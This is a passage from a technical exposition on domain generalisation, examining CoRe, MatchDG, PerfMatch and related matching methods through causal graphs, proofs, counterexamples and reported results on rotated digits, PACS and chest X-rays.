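where C is the average standard deviation of the loss within a group. This suggests setting λ = √ξ, so that protection against larger shifts needs a stronger penalty. However, C is itself at most of order √ζ, which makes the penalty term at most of order √(ξζ), and that never exceeds the larger of ξ and ζ. As stated, the theorem therefore allows an error as large as the penalty, although the steps of the proof seem to support a smaller one.

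Nobody knows ξ in advance, so Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest choosing the largest λ that does not raise the validation loss much. Unlike ordinary training-domain validation, this rule sacrifices some accuracy on familiar data by design.

### The glasses experiment

CoRe was tested on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell whether a person was wearing glasses. In the training set, only the photographs with glasses were compressed, a difference that people can barely see. In a shifted test set, only the photographs without glasses were compressed.

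The CoRe penalty was applied to groups of photographs of the same person wearing glasses. It raised the network's error rate from 2% to 13% on new images that resembled the training set and lowered it from 65% to 28% on shifted images.

The groups worked better when they contained copies of one photograph at different compression levels, and CoRe's error on the shifted images fell to 13%. Two separate photographs of a person also differ in pose, lighting and background, so they show less precisely what the network should ignore. Adding the same copies without the penalty made almost no difference, because they all showed glasses and were all of low quality, so the misleading association remained. Neither kind of group paired a compressed photograph with an uncompressed one, so the network had to generalise from small differences in quality to a larger one.

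Identity mattered in a second task, in which the network had to classify people as men or women. Most of the men in the training images wore glasses, and most of the women did not. When the test images reversed this association, the error rate was 38.5% without the penalty and 24.1% with CoRe, which used only 500 grouped observations in a training set of 16,982 images. Penalising the variance within each class, without regard to identity, did not reduce the error on these test images.

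### MatchDG's causal graph

Mahajan and colleagues extend this approach to several observed domains. Their causal graph corresponds to five equations:

$$o=g_o(y_{\text{true}},\epsilon_o,\epsilon_{od}),\qquad x_c=g_{xc}(o),\qquad x_a=g_{xa}(d,o,\epsilon_{xa})$$

$$x=g_x(x_c,x_a,\epsilon_x),\qquad y=g_y(x_c,\epsilon_y)$$

For an X-ray, the object o is the patient, and y_true is whether the patient has pneumonia. The patient determines the stable features x_c exactly. The hospital d, the patient and some noise determine x_a, which might include the contrast of the image or the position of the lungs. Together, x_c and x_a produce the image x. A radiologist then assigns the recorded label y from x_c, with some noise. Because the graph includes both y_true and y, it can cover tasks where the label causes the image and tasks where the image causes the label.

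The noise term ε_od may be correlated with the domain, so different hospitals can treat different kinds of patients even within a class. The other noise terms are independent of the domain and of one another.

To apply d-separation, replace that correlation with a hidden common cause U of the domain and the object. Three paths then connect D and x_c:

- **D ← U → O → x_c.** Holding O fixed blocks this path.
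- **D → x_a ← O → x_c.** Holding O fixed blocks this path too, and x_a is a collider.
- **D → x_a → x ← x_c.** The image x is a collider, so this path is already blocked.

If the domain is also related to y_true, that relation connects it to x_c only through O, so x_c ⊥ D | O. This result follows more directly from the equations, because x_c is constant once o is fixed.

Holding Y fixed, by contrast, leaves the first path open because neither Y nor Y_true lies on it, so the graph does not imply x_c ⊥ D | Y. The path is also open when nothing is held fixed. The stable features therefore satisfy neither class-conditional nor marginal invariance unless further assumptions hold (Proposition 3).

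Suppose that 80% of handwritten sevens in one domain have a crossbar and 20% in the other do. The crossbar is part of the digit's shape, but a feature that is 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise has a class mean that differs by 0.6 between the domains. A class-conditional penalty therefore discourages the model from using this feature. A given seven either has a crossbar in both domains or lacks one in both, so comparing the same seven across domains shows no difference in the feature.

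Proposition 3 also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those in the graph. Rotated MNIST, one of the paper's benchmarks, violates this assumption. Each domain shows the same handwritten digits at a different angle, so the distribution of digit shapes within each class is the same in every domain. The conflict in Proposition 3 therefore cannot explain any advantage of object matching on this dataset.

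### The PerfMatch objective

PerfMatch uses a match function Ω that equals 1 for two inputs from the same object in different domains and 0 for all other pairs. Mahajan and colleagues first write the objective with a strict constraint:

$$\min_{h,\Phi}\sum_{d=1}^{m}L_d\big(h(\Phi(x)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\Omega(j,k)=1,\ d\ne d'}\mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j^{(d)}),\Phi(x_k^{(d')})\big)=0$$

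In practice, they multiply the sum of distances by λ and add it to the classification loss.

The penalty uses the same formula as RandMatch but pairs examples of the same object instead of random examples of the same class. It therefore no longer penalises a stable feature for varying within a class, so it no longer favours shrinking each class to a point. In the earlier two-dimensional counterexample, inputs with the same x_c differ by 1 in x₁ and by 0 in x₁ − x₂, so the penalty now favours the correct representation, x₁ − x₂.

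The classification loss is still needed to rule out a constant Φ, which cannot predict the label. It requires Φ to preserve what helps predict the label, but not everything about the object.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 applies in the limit of unlimited data from each training domain. It states that x_c is among the representations with zero matching penalty and that, for some λ, a classifier that minimises the PerfMatch objective is f*, the best classifier based on x_c.

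The second part has two assumptions. The object and the domain together must not fully determine any feature that the domain affects. The loss must also be one whose minimiser is the average label given the input, as with squared error and cross-entropy. The proof goes as follows:

1. The object determines x_c, so two inputs from the same object have the same x_c. Setting Φ = x_c therefore makes every matched distance zero.
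2. Suppose that Φ also depends on some part of x_a. Since x_a varies randomly, some matched inputs have different values of it. Their representations then differ and the penalty is positive, so a Φ with zero penalty can depend only on x_c.
3. Among functions of x_c, the one with the lowest loss in domain d is E[Y | x_c, D = d]. The graph implies Y ⊥ D | x_c, so this function is E[Y | x_c] in every domain. It minimises the loss in each domain and therefore also the sum.
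4. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into a weighted penalty.

The second step is incomplete, because a Φ that depends on x_a need not change every time x_a does. In the earlier example, x₁ = x_c + α, where x_c lies between 1 and 3 for positives and between −2 and 0 for negatives. If α varies randomly between 1 and 1.4 in one training domain and between 1.5 and 1.9 in the other, every positive has x₁ ≥ 2 and every negative has x₁ < 2.

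Let Φ be 1 when x₁ ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise. This Φ classifies every training example correctly, and two inputs from the same object always get the same value, so the matching penalty is zero. The theorem's assumption about randomness holds too. But accuracy is only 75% in the test domain, where α = 0.

This Φ is equivalent to a function of x_c on the training inputs and differs from it only at values of α that never occurred in training. The matching condition therefore restricts Φ only over the range of x_a that the training pairs cover.

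The theorem also doesn't show that PerfMatch improves on ERM. It requires that Φ can recover x_c from the input. x_a then adds nothing to the prediction, because the label depends only on x_c and independent noise, so no classifier has a lower expected loss on the training domains than f*. Since Φ = x_c also has zero penalty, f* minimises the objective at every λ, including λ = 0, which is ERM. If PerfMatch helps, it does so when data are limited or when several classifiers fit the training domains equally well and the penalty rules out some of the bad ones.

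### Learning to undo each training angle

Mahajan and colleagues concede that Theorem 1 does not apply to Rotated MNIST, where each domain rotates all its digits by a single angle. With training angles of 0° and α°, a network could learn to recognise digits rotated by α° and turn them back. The two versions of each digit would then have the same representation, so the penalty would be zero, but the network could still fail at any other angle.

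They conjecture that regularising the network's size prevents this in practice. With more training angles, one rule that works at every angle may be simpler than a separate correction for each. This is plausible, but it depends on how networks learn and does not follow from the matching condition.

Random rotations would not be enough either. If each digit's angle varied by up to one degree around its domain's angle, the theorem's assumption would hold, but a network could still learn to undo only rotations close to those in training.

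### What pairs can identify

Proposition 2 states that the data cannot determine x_c uniquely, even when they record which object each input came from and include interventions on the domain. Mahajan and colleagues prove this with a simple model:

$$y=o,\qquad x=o+o\cdot d$$

x_c could equal o. It could also equal o³, with the label and the first term of x both equal to the cube root of x_c. Both choices produce the same inputs and labels in every domain, as would any other invertible function of o. This ambiguity does not harm prediction, because a classifier that receives o³ can recover o.

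Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, show when pairs identify everything except such an invertible function. They call the part that two views of an object share *content* and the part that may change *style*. One of their theorems considers an encoder Φ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(\tilde x)\|^2-H(\Phi(x))$$

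where x and x̃ are two views of the same object. The entropy H is largest when the outputs spread evenly over their range, so it rules out a constant without using any labels. It also favours keeping all of the content, including parts that do not help to predict a particular label.

The theorem assumes that a smooth, invertible function maps content and style to the image, and that Φ has as many outputs as there are content variables. Every style variable must also have some chance of changing, and its new value must be able to fall anywhere in a small region around the old one. Small changes are enough because they occur throughout the space of styles, and together they force Φ to ignore style everywhere in it. Rotated MNIST does not meet the condition on style changes because its digits appear only at a few separate angles.

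In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content. It explained about 7% of the variation in style when the two were independent, but 80% when content influenced style. A representation that leaves out a feature's own variation can therefore still help predict that feature. For example, if certain objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds, a representation of the object alone carries some information about the background.

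### Where same-object pairs come from

The most direct source of matched pairs is repeated measurement, such as several photographs of one person or scans of one tissue sample under different microscopes. These pairs occur naturally, but the two examples may differ in ways that matter for the label. For example, a patient's pneumonia may have improved between two X-rays.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used simulated stick figures to control the association between age and movement. Children moved more than adults in the training images and less in the test images. An ordinary network misclassified 41% of the test figures. CoRe reduced the error to 9% using only 50 pairs of images that showed the same figure in different postures.

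Data augmentation creates pairs by editing an existing example. To stop a network from relying on grey to recognise elephants, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen paired 250 photographs of elephants with greyscale copies. When they changed the colours of the test images, the penalty reduced the error from 52% to 30%. On unchanged images, it raised the error from 24% to 30%.

An edit may not isolate the intended feature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of computer-generated images from seven classes of object. When they made pairs by rotating the finished image, a linear classifier on the representation identified the class with an accuracy of 0.33, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. When they rotated only the object, in the simulator, accuracy was 1.00. The encoder trained on rotated images kept the background colour almost perfectly, because rotation leaves it unchanged,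 but lost much of the information about the object. For text, *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a case with reviews in which adding counterfactual examples does not produce a robust classifier.

Even perfect pairs help only if the spurious feature differs within them. In the X-ray test with shifted lungs, two images of one healthy patient from different training hospitals would both be shifted, though by different distances. A Φ that encodes only whether the lungs are shifted would also have zero matching penalty. It would be penalised if the pairs were made by moving an image up or down.

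*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) calls this requirement coverage and adds a second, precision, which means that the pairs must not lead the method to discard useful features. An ordinary matching penalty penalises every difference between paired examples, including accidental differences in stable features. GRIT instead takes features from a fixed, pretrained network and finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most. It completely removes only those directions before training a classifier.

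This works if the unwanted variation is larger than the noise in the pairs. Under the paper's assumptions, the error from estimating the directions shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs and grows with the ratio of the noise to the weakest unwanted variation. GRIT had higher average accuracy than a matching penalty on the same pairs in 15 of 16 comparisons across two image datasets and eight training objectives.

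Adding more pairs that vary one feature does not make up for having no pairs that vary another. On UrbanCars, a set of car images with two spurious features, Bai and colleagues used some pairs that changed the background and others that changed an object next to the car. Using both kinds gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either alone. Many datasets have no pairs of the same object across domains, so a method has to infer pairs from the data.

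## How MatchDG finds matches when objects are unknown

MatchDG infers the missing pairs in two phases. In Phase I, a network learns a representation from the class and domain labels, and the algorithm pairs examples that are close in that representation and have the same class but different domains. Phase II trains a new classifier with a penalty on the distance between paired examples. The objective is the same as PerfMatch's, but with inferred pairs instead of true ones.

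### Building the first pairs

Mahajan and colleagues' algorithm starts from random pairs. For each class, it chooses the domain with the most examples of that class as the base domain. It then pairs each of those examples with a random example of the same class from each of the other domains.

Suppose three domains contain 300, 200 and 100 cats, and 100, 150 and 250 dogs. The first domain is then the base for cats and the third is the base for dogs. The resulting table has 300 + 250 = 550 rows and one column per domain. Some cats from the other two domains appear in several rows. If the third domain were the base for cats, the table would have only 100 rows of cats and would omit at least 200 of the first domain's cats.

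Training batches consist of whole rows from this table, so every domain contributes the same number of images to each batch.

### The contrastive loss

A contrastive loss is low when an example is more similar to its match than to a set of other examples. For an example x_j and its match x_k, the Phase I loss is

$$\ell(x_j,x_k)=-\log\frac{e^{\,s(j,k)/\tau}}{e^{\,s(j,k)/\tau}+\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq y_j}e^{\,s(j,i)/\tau}}$$

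Here s(j, k) is the cosine similarity of Φ(x_j) and Φ(x_k), which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The sum is over the examples in the batch from other classes. The temperature τ > 0 controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

Take an example with similarity 0.8 to its match, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two examples of other classes. At τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are e^1.6 = 4.95, e^1 = 2.72 and e^0.4 = 1.49. The match has 4.95/9.16 = 54% of the total, so the loss is −log 0.54 = 0.615. At τ = 0.05 the exponents are 16, 10 and 4, the match has 99.75% of the total, and the loss is only 0.0025. The second row below shows what happens if one of the other-class examples is more similar than the match:

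| Match | Other classes | Loss at τ = 0.5 | Loss at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.615 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.925 | 2.127 |

A low temperature therefore concentrates training on examples that are too close to another class, and on the nearest of the competing examples. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the weight on each competing example as proportional to e^(s/τ). In the first row, the example with s = 0.5 gets 65% of the weight on other classes at τ = 0.5, and 99.8% at τ = 0.05.

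The published MatchDG experiments use a temperature of 0.05 throughout, although an earlier version of the paper used 0.5 on PACS. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) explains that in ordinary unsupervised contrastive learning, such a low temperature strongly pushes apart images with similar content, because the loss uses every other image as a negative example. MatchDG avoids much of this problem by not using same-class examples as negatives.

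That choice also means that the loss pushes away only examples of other classes, so it doesn't separate two different handwritten sevens. The loss could be just as low if all sevens had the same representation as if each seven shared its representation only with its own rotated copies. But if they all did, every seven in another domain would be equally near, and choosing the nearest would be no better than choosing at random.

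### Re-pairing and early stopping

Every t epochs (passes through the table), the algorithm replaces the partners. For each example in the base domain, it picks the nearest same-class example in each other domain. In a separate implementation, documented in Marr Lab's *Trainer MatchDG*, the user sets t.

The re-pairing step uses Euclidean distance, while the loss uses cosine similarity, so the two can rank candidates differently. For an example at (1, 0), a candidate at (3, 0) has cosine similarity 1 and distance 2, while a candidate at (1, 1) has cosine similarity 0.71 and distance 1. The first candidate is a perfect match under the loss, but re-pairing would choose the second.

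Re-pairing only helps if examples of the same class still differ in the representation, and long training may remove these differences. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), contrastive training with class labels often collapses each class to a single point. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied a related loss that pulls together all examples of a class. They proved that any representation that minimises this loss is constant within each class on the training examples, which are the examples MatchDG has to match.

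Their simulation had two classes with two subclasses each, like fluffy and short-haired dogs and cats. All four groups were clearly separate after 45 epochs, but the subclasses merged with further training. MatchDG may be less prone to this, since it pulls on one partner at a time and its low temperature weakens the pull once the classes are well apart. In the worked example, the pull on the matched pair is almost 20 times weaker at τ = 0.05 than at τ = 0.5.

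Still, the result is a good reason to stop Phase I early. Mahajan and colleagues train for at most 50 epochs and choose the stopping point by how often an example's true partner is among its ten nearest candidates in the validation data. This requires known pairs, so they make some by augmentation. They leave the other Phase I settings at their defaults.

This stopping rule guards against collapse by favouring representations that preserve an image's identity, but it is a weaker check on whether they ignore the domain. An X-ray and a cropped copy of it come from the same hospital, so a network that also encodes the hospital can still place them close together.

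### Training the classifier

At the end of Phase I, the algorithm computes the nearest neighbours once more and keeps only the resulting table of pairs. Phase II trains a different network on the classification loss plus λ times the distance between paired examples. This network starts "from scratch", meaning it does not reuse the Phase I weights, but for PACS and the chest X-rays it has already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

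Only the pairs carry over, so the two networks can have different designs. For PACS, Phase I always used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, even when the final classifier was the smaller ResNet-18 or AlexNet. According to the earlier version of the paper, the phases are separate because the classification loss could interfere with learning the matches, for example when one domain has many more examples than the others.

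Nearest-neighbour matching can leave some images out of the match table, a problem that random matching mostly avoids. Many sevens in the base domain may have the same nearest neighbour in another domain, while other sevens there are not matched to any base-domain image. To include these images in training, each Phase II batch combines rows from the table with random examples from all training domains. The table rows contribute both the classification loss and the matching penalty, while the random examples contribute only the classification loss.

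### Same class is not same object

The justification for Phase I is Assumption 1, which concerns distances between stable features. If examples i and j belong to the same class and k belongs to another, the assumption is that

$$\mathrm{dist}(x_{c,i},\,x_{c,j})<\mathrm{dist}(x_{c,i},\,x_{c,k})$$

This assumption supports learning a representation that separates classes well, because x_c itself separates them. But the algorithm has to choose between candidates of the *same* class, and the assumption doesn't imply which of them is closest in x_c. The algorithm can identify the closest candidate only if closeness in the learned representation reflects stable features rather than spurious ones.

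The paper's two-dimensional counterexample violates Assumption 1. To satisfy it, Mahajan and colleagues move both classes a distance κ > 1.5 away from zero and raise α to match. This makes the gap between the classes, 2κ, larger than the spread of x_c within each class, which is 3.

With κ = 2, the training domains look like this:

| Domain | α | x_c, positives | x_c, negatives | x₁, positives | x₁, negatives |
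|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 3 | 3 to 5 | −4 to −2 | 6 to 8 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 | −5 to −3 | 6 to 8 | −1 to 1 |

Assumption 1 now holds, but it does not lead to the right matches. Examples of the same class differ by at most 3 in x_c, and examples of different classes differ by at least 4. In x₁, same-class examples differ by at most 2 and different-class examples by at least 5, so this unreliable coordinate separates the classes even better than the stable feature does. A Phase I network could easily learn x₁.

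Suppose MatchDG matches examples by x₁. A positive with x_c = 4 in the first domain has x₁ = 7. Its nearest neighbour in the second domain also has x₁ = 7, but its x_c is 3. The correct partner, with x_c = 4, has x₁ = 8. With plenty of data, every match is wrong by 1 in the stable feature. Phase II then penalises the correct representation, x₁ − x₂, because it differs by 1 within each pair, but does not penalise x₁, which fails in the test domain.

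Re-pairing may reinforce such a mistake. If the network relies partly on brightness, it will tend to match dark photographs with dark paintings, and pulling these pairs together does not train it to ignore brightness. Random pairs would often combine dark and bright images and so penalise the use of brightness, but they would also penalise the use of stable differences within the class.

The earlier version of the paper included a theorem intended to address this gap. The theorem assumes that any two same-class examples from different domains differ by at most δ_c in their stable features and by at least δ_a in every feature that the domain affects, with δ_c < δ_a. It concludes that even random matching can give the best classifier based on x_c, for some λ. However, a network can still lower the penalty on a spurious feature by shrinking the feature's scale, and the proof does not rule this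 out. The same version also states that recovering x_c is not guaranteed.

### How many matches are correct

Whether Phase I finds objects in practice is an empirical question. Mahajan and colleagues could test it on Rotated MNIST and Rotated Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothing, because the true pairs are known there. They trained on five angles from 15° to 75° and used three measures:

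- **Overlap** is the percentage of true pairs that are also matches under the algorithm.
- **Top-10 overlap** is the percentage of true pairs in which the partner is among the ten nearest candidates.
- **Mean rank** is the average position of the true partner when the candidates are in order of distance, with 0 for the nearest.

The digit data had 2,000 images per domain, or about 200 per class, and the fashion data had 10,000, or about 1,000 per class. The table includes the scores that random same-class matching would get. "ERM" means matching by the last layer of an ordinary classifier. "Oracle start" means beginning Phase I with the true pairs. The fashion results are from the published paper, and the digit results are from its earlier version.

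| Data | Method | Overlap | Top-10 overlap | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random | 0.5% | 5% | about 100 |
| Digits | ERM | 16.4% | 47.3% | 28.3 |
| Digits | MatchDG | 26.8% | 58.9% | 21.4 |
| Digits | MatchDG, oracle start | 37.5% | 70.6% | 12.8 |
| Fashion | Random | 0.1% | 1% | about 500 |
| Fashion | ERM | 2.1% | 11.1% | 224.3 |
| Fashion | MatchDG | 17.9% | 43.1% | 89.0 |
| Fashion | MatchDG, oracle start | 56.2% | 87.2% | 7.3 |

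MatchDG clearly does much more than match by class. Most of its matches are still wrong, but on average the true partner is among the nearest tenth or so of the candidates. Overlap is lower on fashion partly because there are more candidates. With only 2,000 fashion images per domain, overlap rose to 38.5% and mean rank fell to 15.9. But as a share of the candidates in the class, the mean rank fell only from about 9% to 8%.

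Phase I finds better matches when it starts from the oracle pairs. But even with every pair correct at the start, its final representation recovered only 37.5% of the digit pairs, so a poor start is not the only source of error.

These datasets are also favourable to the method. Two sevens in one domain have the same angle and differ only in the digit itself, so there are no differences in brightness or background that could mislead the search within a class. PACS and the chest X-rays do have such differences, but their true pairs are unknown, so nobody can measure match quality on them this way.

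Re-pairing accounts for much of the success. The published paper compares Phase I with a version that keeps its initial random pairs throughout:

| Data | Pairs | Overlap | Top-10 overlap | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Updated | 28.9% | 64.2% | 18.6 |
| Digits | Fixed | 12.3% | 37.9% | 37.8 |
| Fashion | Updated | 17.9% | 43.1% | 89.0 |
| Fashion | Fixed | 7.7% | 23.8% | 153.9 |

On both datasets, the overlap slightly more than doubles when MatchDG updates the pairs. The earlier version reported a roughly eightfold gain on fashion, from 3.2% to 24.9%, so the size of the benefit seems to depend on details of training. On the digits in that version, contrastive training with fixed pairs reached an overlap of 14.3%, lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained with ERM.

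### What remains after Phase II

Mahajan and colleagues repeated the measurements on the networks trained in Phase II, and much of the match quality had gone:

| Data | Method | Overlap | Top-10 overlap | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | RandMatch | 2.2% | 13.5% | 75.5 |
| Digits | MatchDG, Phase II | 17.7% | 41.8% | 39.6 |
| Digits | PerfMatch | 78.2% | 95.5% | 1.84 |
| Fashion | RandMatch | 0.5% | 3.2% | 420.0 |
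| Fashion | MatchDG, Phase II | 1.8% | 8.5% | 296.5 |
| Fashion | PerfMatch | 9.2% | 30.5% | 114.7 |

On fashion, MatchDG's overlap fell from 17.9% to 1.8%. One likely cause is that Phase II applies the penalty to the network's last layer, whose ten class scores may not preserve the differences between one shirt and another. Even PerfMatch, which trained on the true pairs, had an overlap of only 9.2%.

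More surprisingly, the final MatchDG network did worse than ERM on all three measures for fashion. The digit results in the earlier version are mixed. Overlap was slightly higher than for ERM, but top-10 overlap was 42.9% against 47.3%, and mean rank was 35.9 against 28.3. Incorrect pairs could plausibly explain these results, because they shrink each class towards a point, as the random pairs discussed earlier do, and RandMatch's results are close to chance.

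It is less clear whether this matters for prediction. In *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) treat a low mean rank as a sign that a network has learned stable features. They found that RandMatch was more accurate than ERM on unseen angles but had a worse mean rank, and concluded that RandMatch had improved accuracy without learning stable features.

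Mean rank is an imperfect measure of whether a model uses stable features. A classifier that gave every image of a seven the same output at every angle would use only stable features, yet its mean rank would be no better than chance, because mean rank improves when a model keeps details that identify an image, even if the label does not depend on them. A version of the slab data supports the researchers' conclusion better, because they could randomise the spurious feature directly. RandMatch relied on that feature more than PerfMatch did, although it was accurate when the test domain resembled the training domains.

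### How accuracy depends on correct matches

To measure the value of correct matches, Mahajan and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of which a chosen share were true and the rest were random within the class. These are the accuracies on the unseen angles of 0° and 90°:

| Share of true pairs | Digits | Fashion |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 93.4% | 77.0% |
| About 25% | 93.8% | 77.8% |
| About 50% | 94.0% | 78.0% |
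| About 75% | 94.7% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy rises at every step, but the first gains are small and within the variation between runs. Half of the total gain on digits, and more than half on fashion, comes from replacing the last quarter of random pairs. Even with a minority of wrong pairs, the penalty may still act on stable differences within a class.

This experiment suggests that MatchDG's overlap of 18% to 29% is worth less than one percentage point, but it may understate the benefit because its wrong pairs were random, whereas MatchDG's are close neighbours. A seven matched with a different seven of nearly the same shape adds little to the penalty on shape, so near misses may be almost as useful as true pairs. Overlap counts near misses as errors, so top-10 overlap and mean rank are probably better measures of how useful the matches are.

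### Adding augmented pairs

MDGHybrid, a variant from the same paper, adds pairs that are known to be correct. It keeps the inferred matches and also pairs each image with an augmented copy of itself. The two kinds of pair have separate weights:

$$\min_{h,\Phi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{m}L_d\big(h(\Phi(x)),y\big)+\lambda_1\sum_{\text{inferred pairs}}\mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j),\Phi(x_k)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{\text{augmented pairs}}\mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x),\Phi(\tilde x)\big)$$

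where x̃ is the augmented copy of x. The augmented pairs do not depend on Phase I, so they are useful even if its matches are poor. They also act on features that inferred pairs can miss. One such feature is the position of the lungs in the X-ray test, which random cropping changes.

Augmentation covers only the changes that someone thought to make. Mahajan and colleagues used random crops and horizontal flips on the X-rays, and on PACS they also changed colours and converted images to greyscale. None of these turns a photograph into a sketch, so examples of that difference still have to come from the inferred pairs.

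Judging by the weights selected in validation, the augmented pairs seem to provide much of the benefit of matching on PACS. With ResNet-18, the selected weight for the inferred pairs was between 0.5 and 5 when MatchDG used them alone. In MDGHybrid, it was only 0.01 or 0.1, while the weight for the augmented pairs was 0.1 for every test domain.

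## How MatchDG performs on unseen domains

The original 2021 tests of MatchDG cover rotated images, PACS and the chest X-rays with shifted lungs. MatchDG's lead over ERM varies widely across the three.

### Rotated digits and clothing

For the main rotation test, Mahajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on images at five, three or two angles, then measured its accuracy at 0° and 90°. Each training angle had 2,000 digits or 10,000 pictures of clothing. They also ran CSD, a method that separates what the domains have in common from what is specific to each, and predicts from the common part. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

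| Data | Training angles | ERM | IRM | CSD | RandMatch | MatchDG | PerfMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Digits | 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| Digits | 30°, 45° | 59.7 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| Fashion | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 77.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
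| Fashion | 30°, 45°, 60° | 36.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 | 54.0 |
| Fashion | 30°, 45° | 26.1 | 26.6 | 24.2 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 41.8 |

MatchDG scored highest in every row among methods that did not know the true pairs. On digits, its lead over ERM grew from 2.1 points with five angles to 10.0 with two. With two angles, matching random same-class pairs improved on ERM by 4.1 points, and using inferred pairs added another 5.9, so the choice of pairs mattered more than matching alone.

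Wrong pairs also did more harm with fewer training angles. On digits, MatchDG achieved 70% of PerfMatch's gain over ERM with five angles, but only 48% with two. But using fewer angles also put the test images further from the training images. With five angles, each test angle is 15° from the nearest training angle, while with just 30° and 45°, the 90° images are 45° away. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the number of training domains from the effect of their distance to the unseen one.

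On both datasets, MatchDG was more accurate than classifiers trained on about 75% true pairs and 25% random ones, although fewer than a third of the pairs it inferred were true. This supports the idea that a close but incorrect match is almost as useful as a true one. Some of the advantage may instead come from the extra random images in MatchDG's Phase II batches.

### Results in the DomainBed set-up

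An appendix to the same paper includes a less favourable result for MatchDG. The experiment follows DomainBed's design and uses a small convolutional network and far more images. Each of six angles from 0° to 75° serves in turn as the test domain. MatchDG averaged 97.6%, RandMatch 97.1% and ERM 98.0%. MatchDG beat ERM only at 0°, by 0.3 points, and trailed it by 1.6 points at 75°.

Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the small network explains this result. They also used it in Phase I to keep the comparison fair. But ERM misclassified only 2% of the images, so there was little room for improvement. There may also have been no true pairs, because in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divide the images among the angles, so each image appears at only one angle. It is unclear whether Mahajan and colleagues used this split, since they describe their version as having all 70,000 images in each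 domain.

Matching looked better in another appendix test that used less data, with 1,000 images per angle and an older network called LeNet. ERM averaged 94.1%, RandMatch 97.1% and MatchDG 97.4%. However, the test used the same digits for training and testing, which makes the task easier, and MatchDG's inferred pairs improved on random pairs by only 0.3 points.

### PACS

PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, and each of its four styles serves in turn as the unseen domain. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. It includes RSC, a competing method from 2020 that hides the most predictive features during training so the network has to learn others.

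| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| RandMatch | 69.7 | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| MatchDG | 69.9 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| MDGHybrid | 70.5 | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| RSC | 76.1 | 85.2 | 87.8 |

With ResNet-18, MatchDG improved on ERM by 1.5 points. Switching ERM from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 gained 4.0 points, although the two figures come from different papers. RSC had the highest average with all three networks. Mahajan and colleagues object that RSC's paper does not disclose how its model was selected. When they tuned MDGHybrid on the test domain, it reached 85.5% with ResNet-18, slightly above RSC.

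The ResNet-50 comparison is weaker than it looks because the ERM figure comes from a separate run by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. MatchDG scored 4.2 points higher than that run on cartoons and 2.5 points lower on art paintings. RandMatch scored 3.8 points higher on cartoons and 5.9 points lower on art paintings. For cartoons, both methods used a penalty weight of 0.01, the smallest in the search, so other differences in training probably explain much of the change.

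MDGHybrid's gain over MatchDG is more informative, since the same researchers ran both. With ResNet-50, MDGHybrid scored 1.4 points higher on average and 3.9 points higher on sketches. Adding pairs made by augmentation therefore helped more than replacing random pairs with inferred ones, which added 0.6 points.

### The chest X-rays

The chest X-ray test is the only one of the three with a deliberately misleading feature. Each source had 800 training images, with equal numbers of images with and without pneumonia. The network was a pretrained DenseNet-121. The table shows accuracy in percent on the source left out of training, and the last row shows what ERM achieved when it trained on that source:

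| Method | RSNA | ChexPert | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| IRM | 57.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| CSD | 58.6 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| RandMatch | 56.3 | 55.3 | 53.1 |
| MatchDG | 58.2 | 59.0 | 53.2 |
| MDGHybrid | 64.3 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| ERM trained on the target | 73.8 | 66.5 | 59.9 |

MDGHybrid had the highest accuracy on RSNA and NIH, but MatchDG without augmented pairs was worse than ERM on ChexPert and no better on NIH. Each source had 400 test images, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points from sampling alone. MDGHybrid's 9.2-point lead over ERM on RSNA is too large to dismiss as noise, but MatchDG's differences from ERM, which range from −1.9 to +3.1 points, could be noise.

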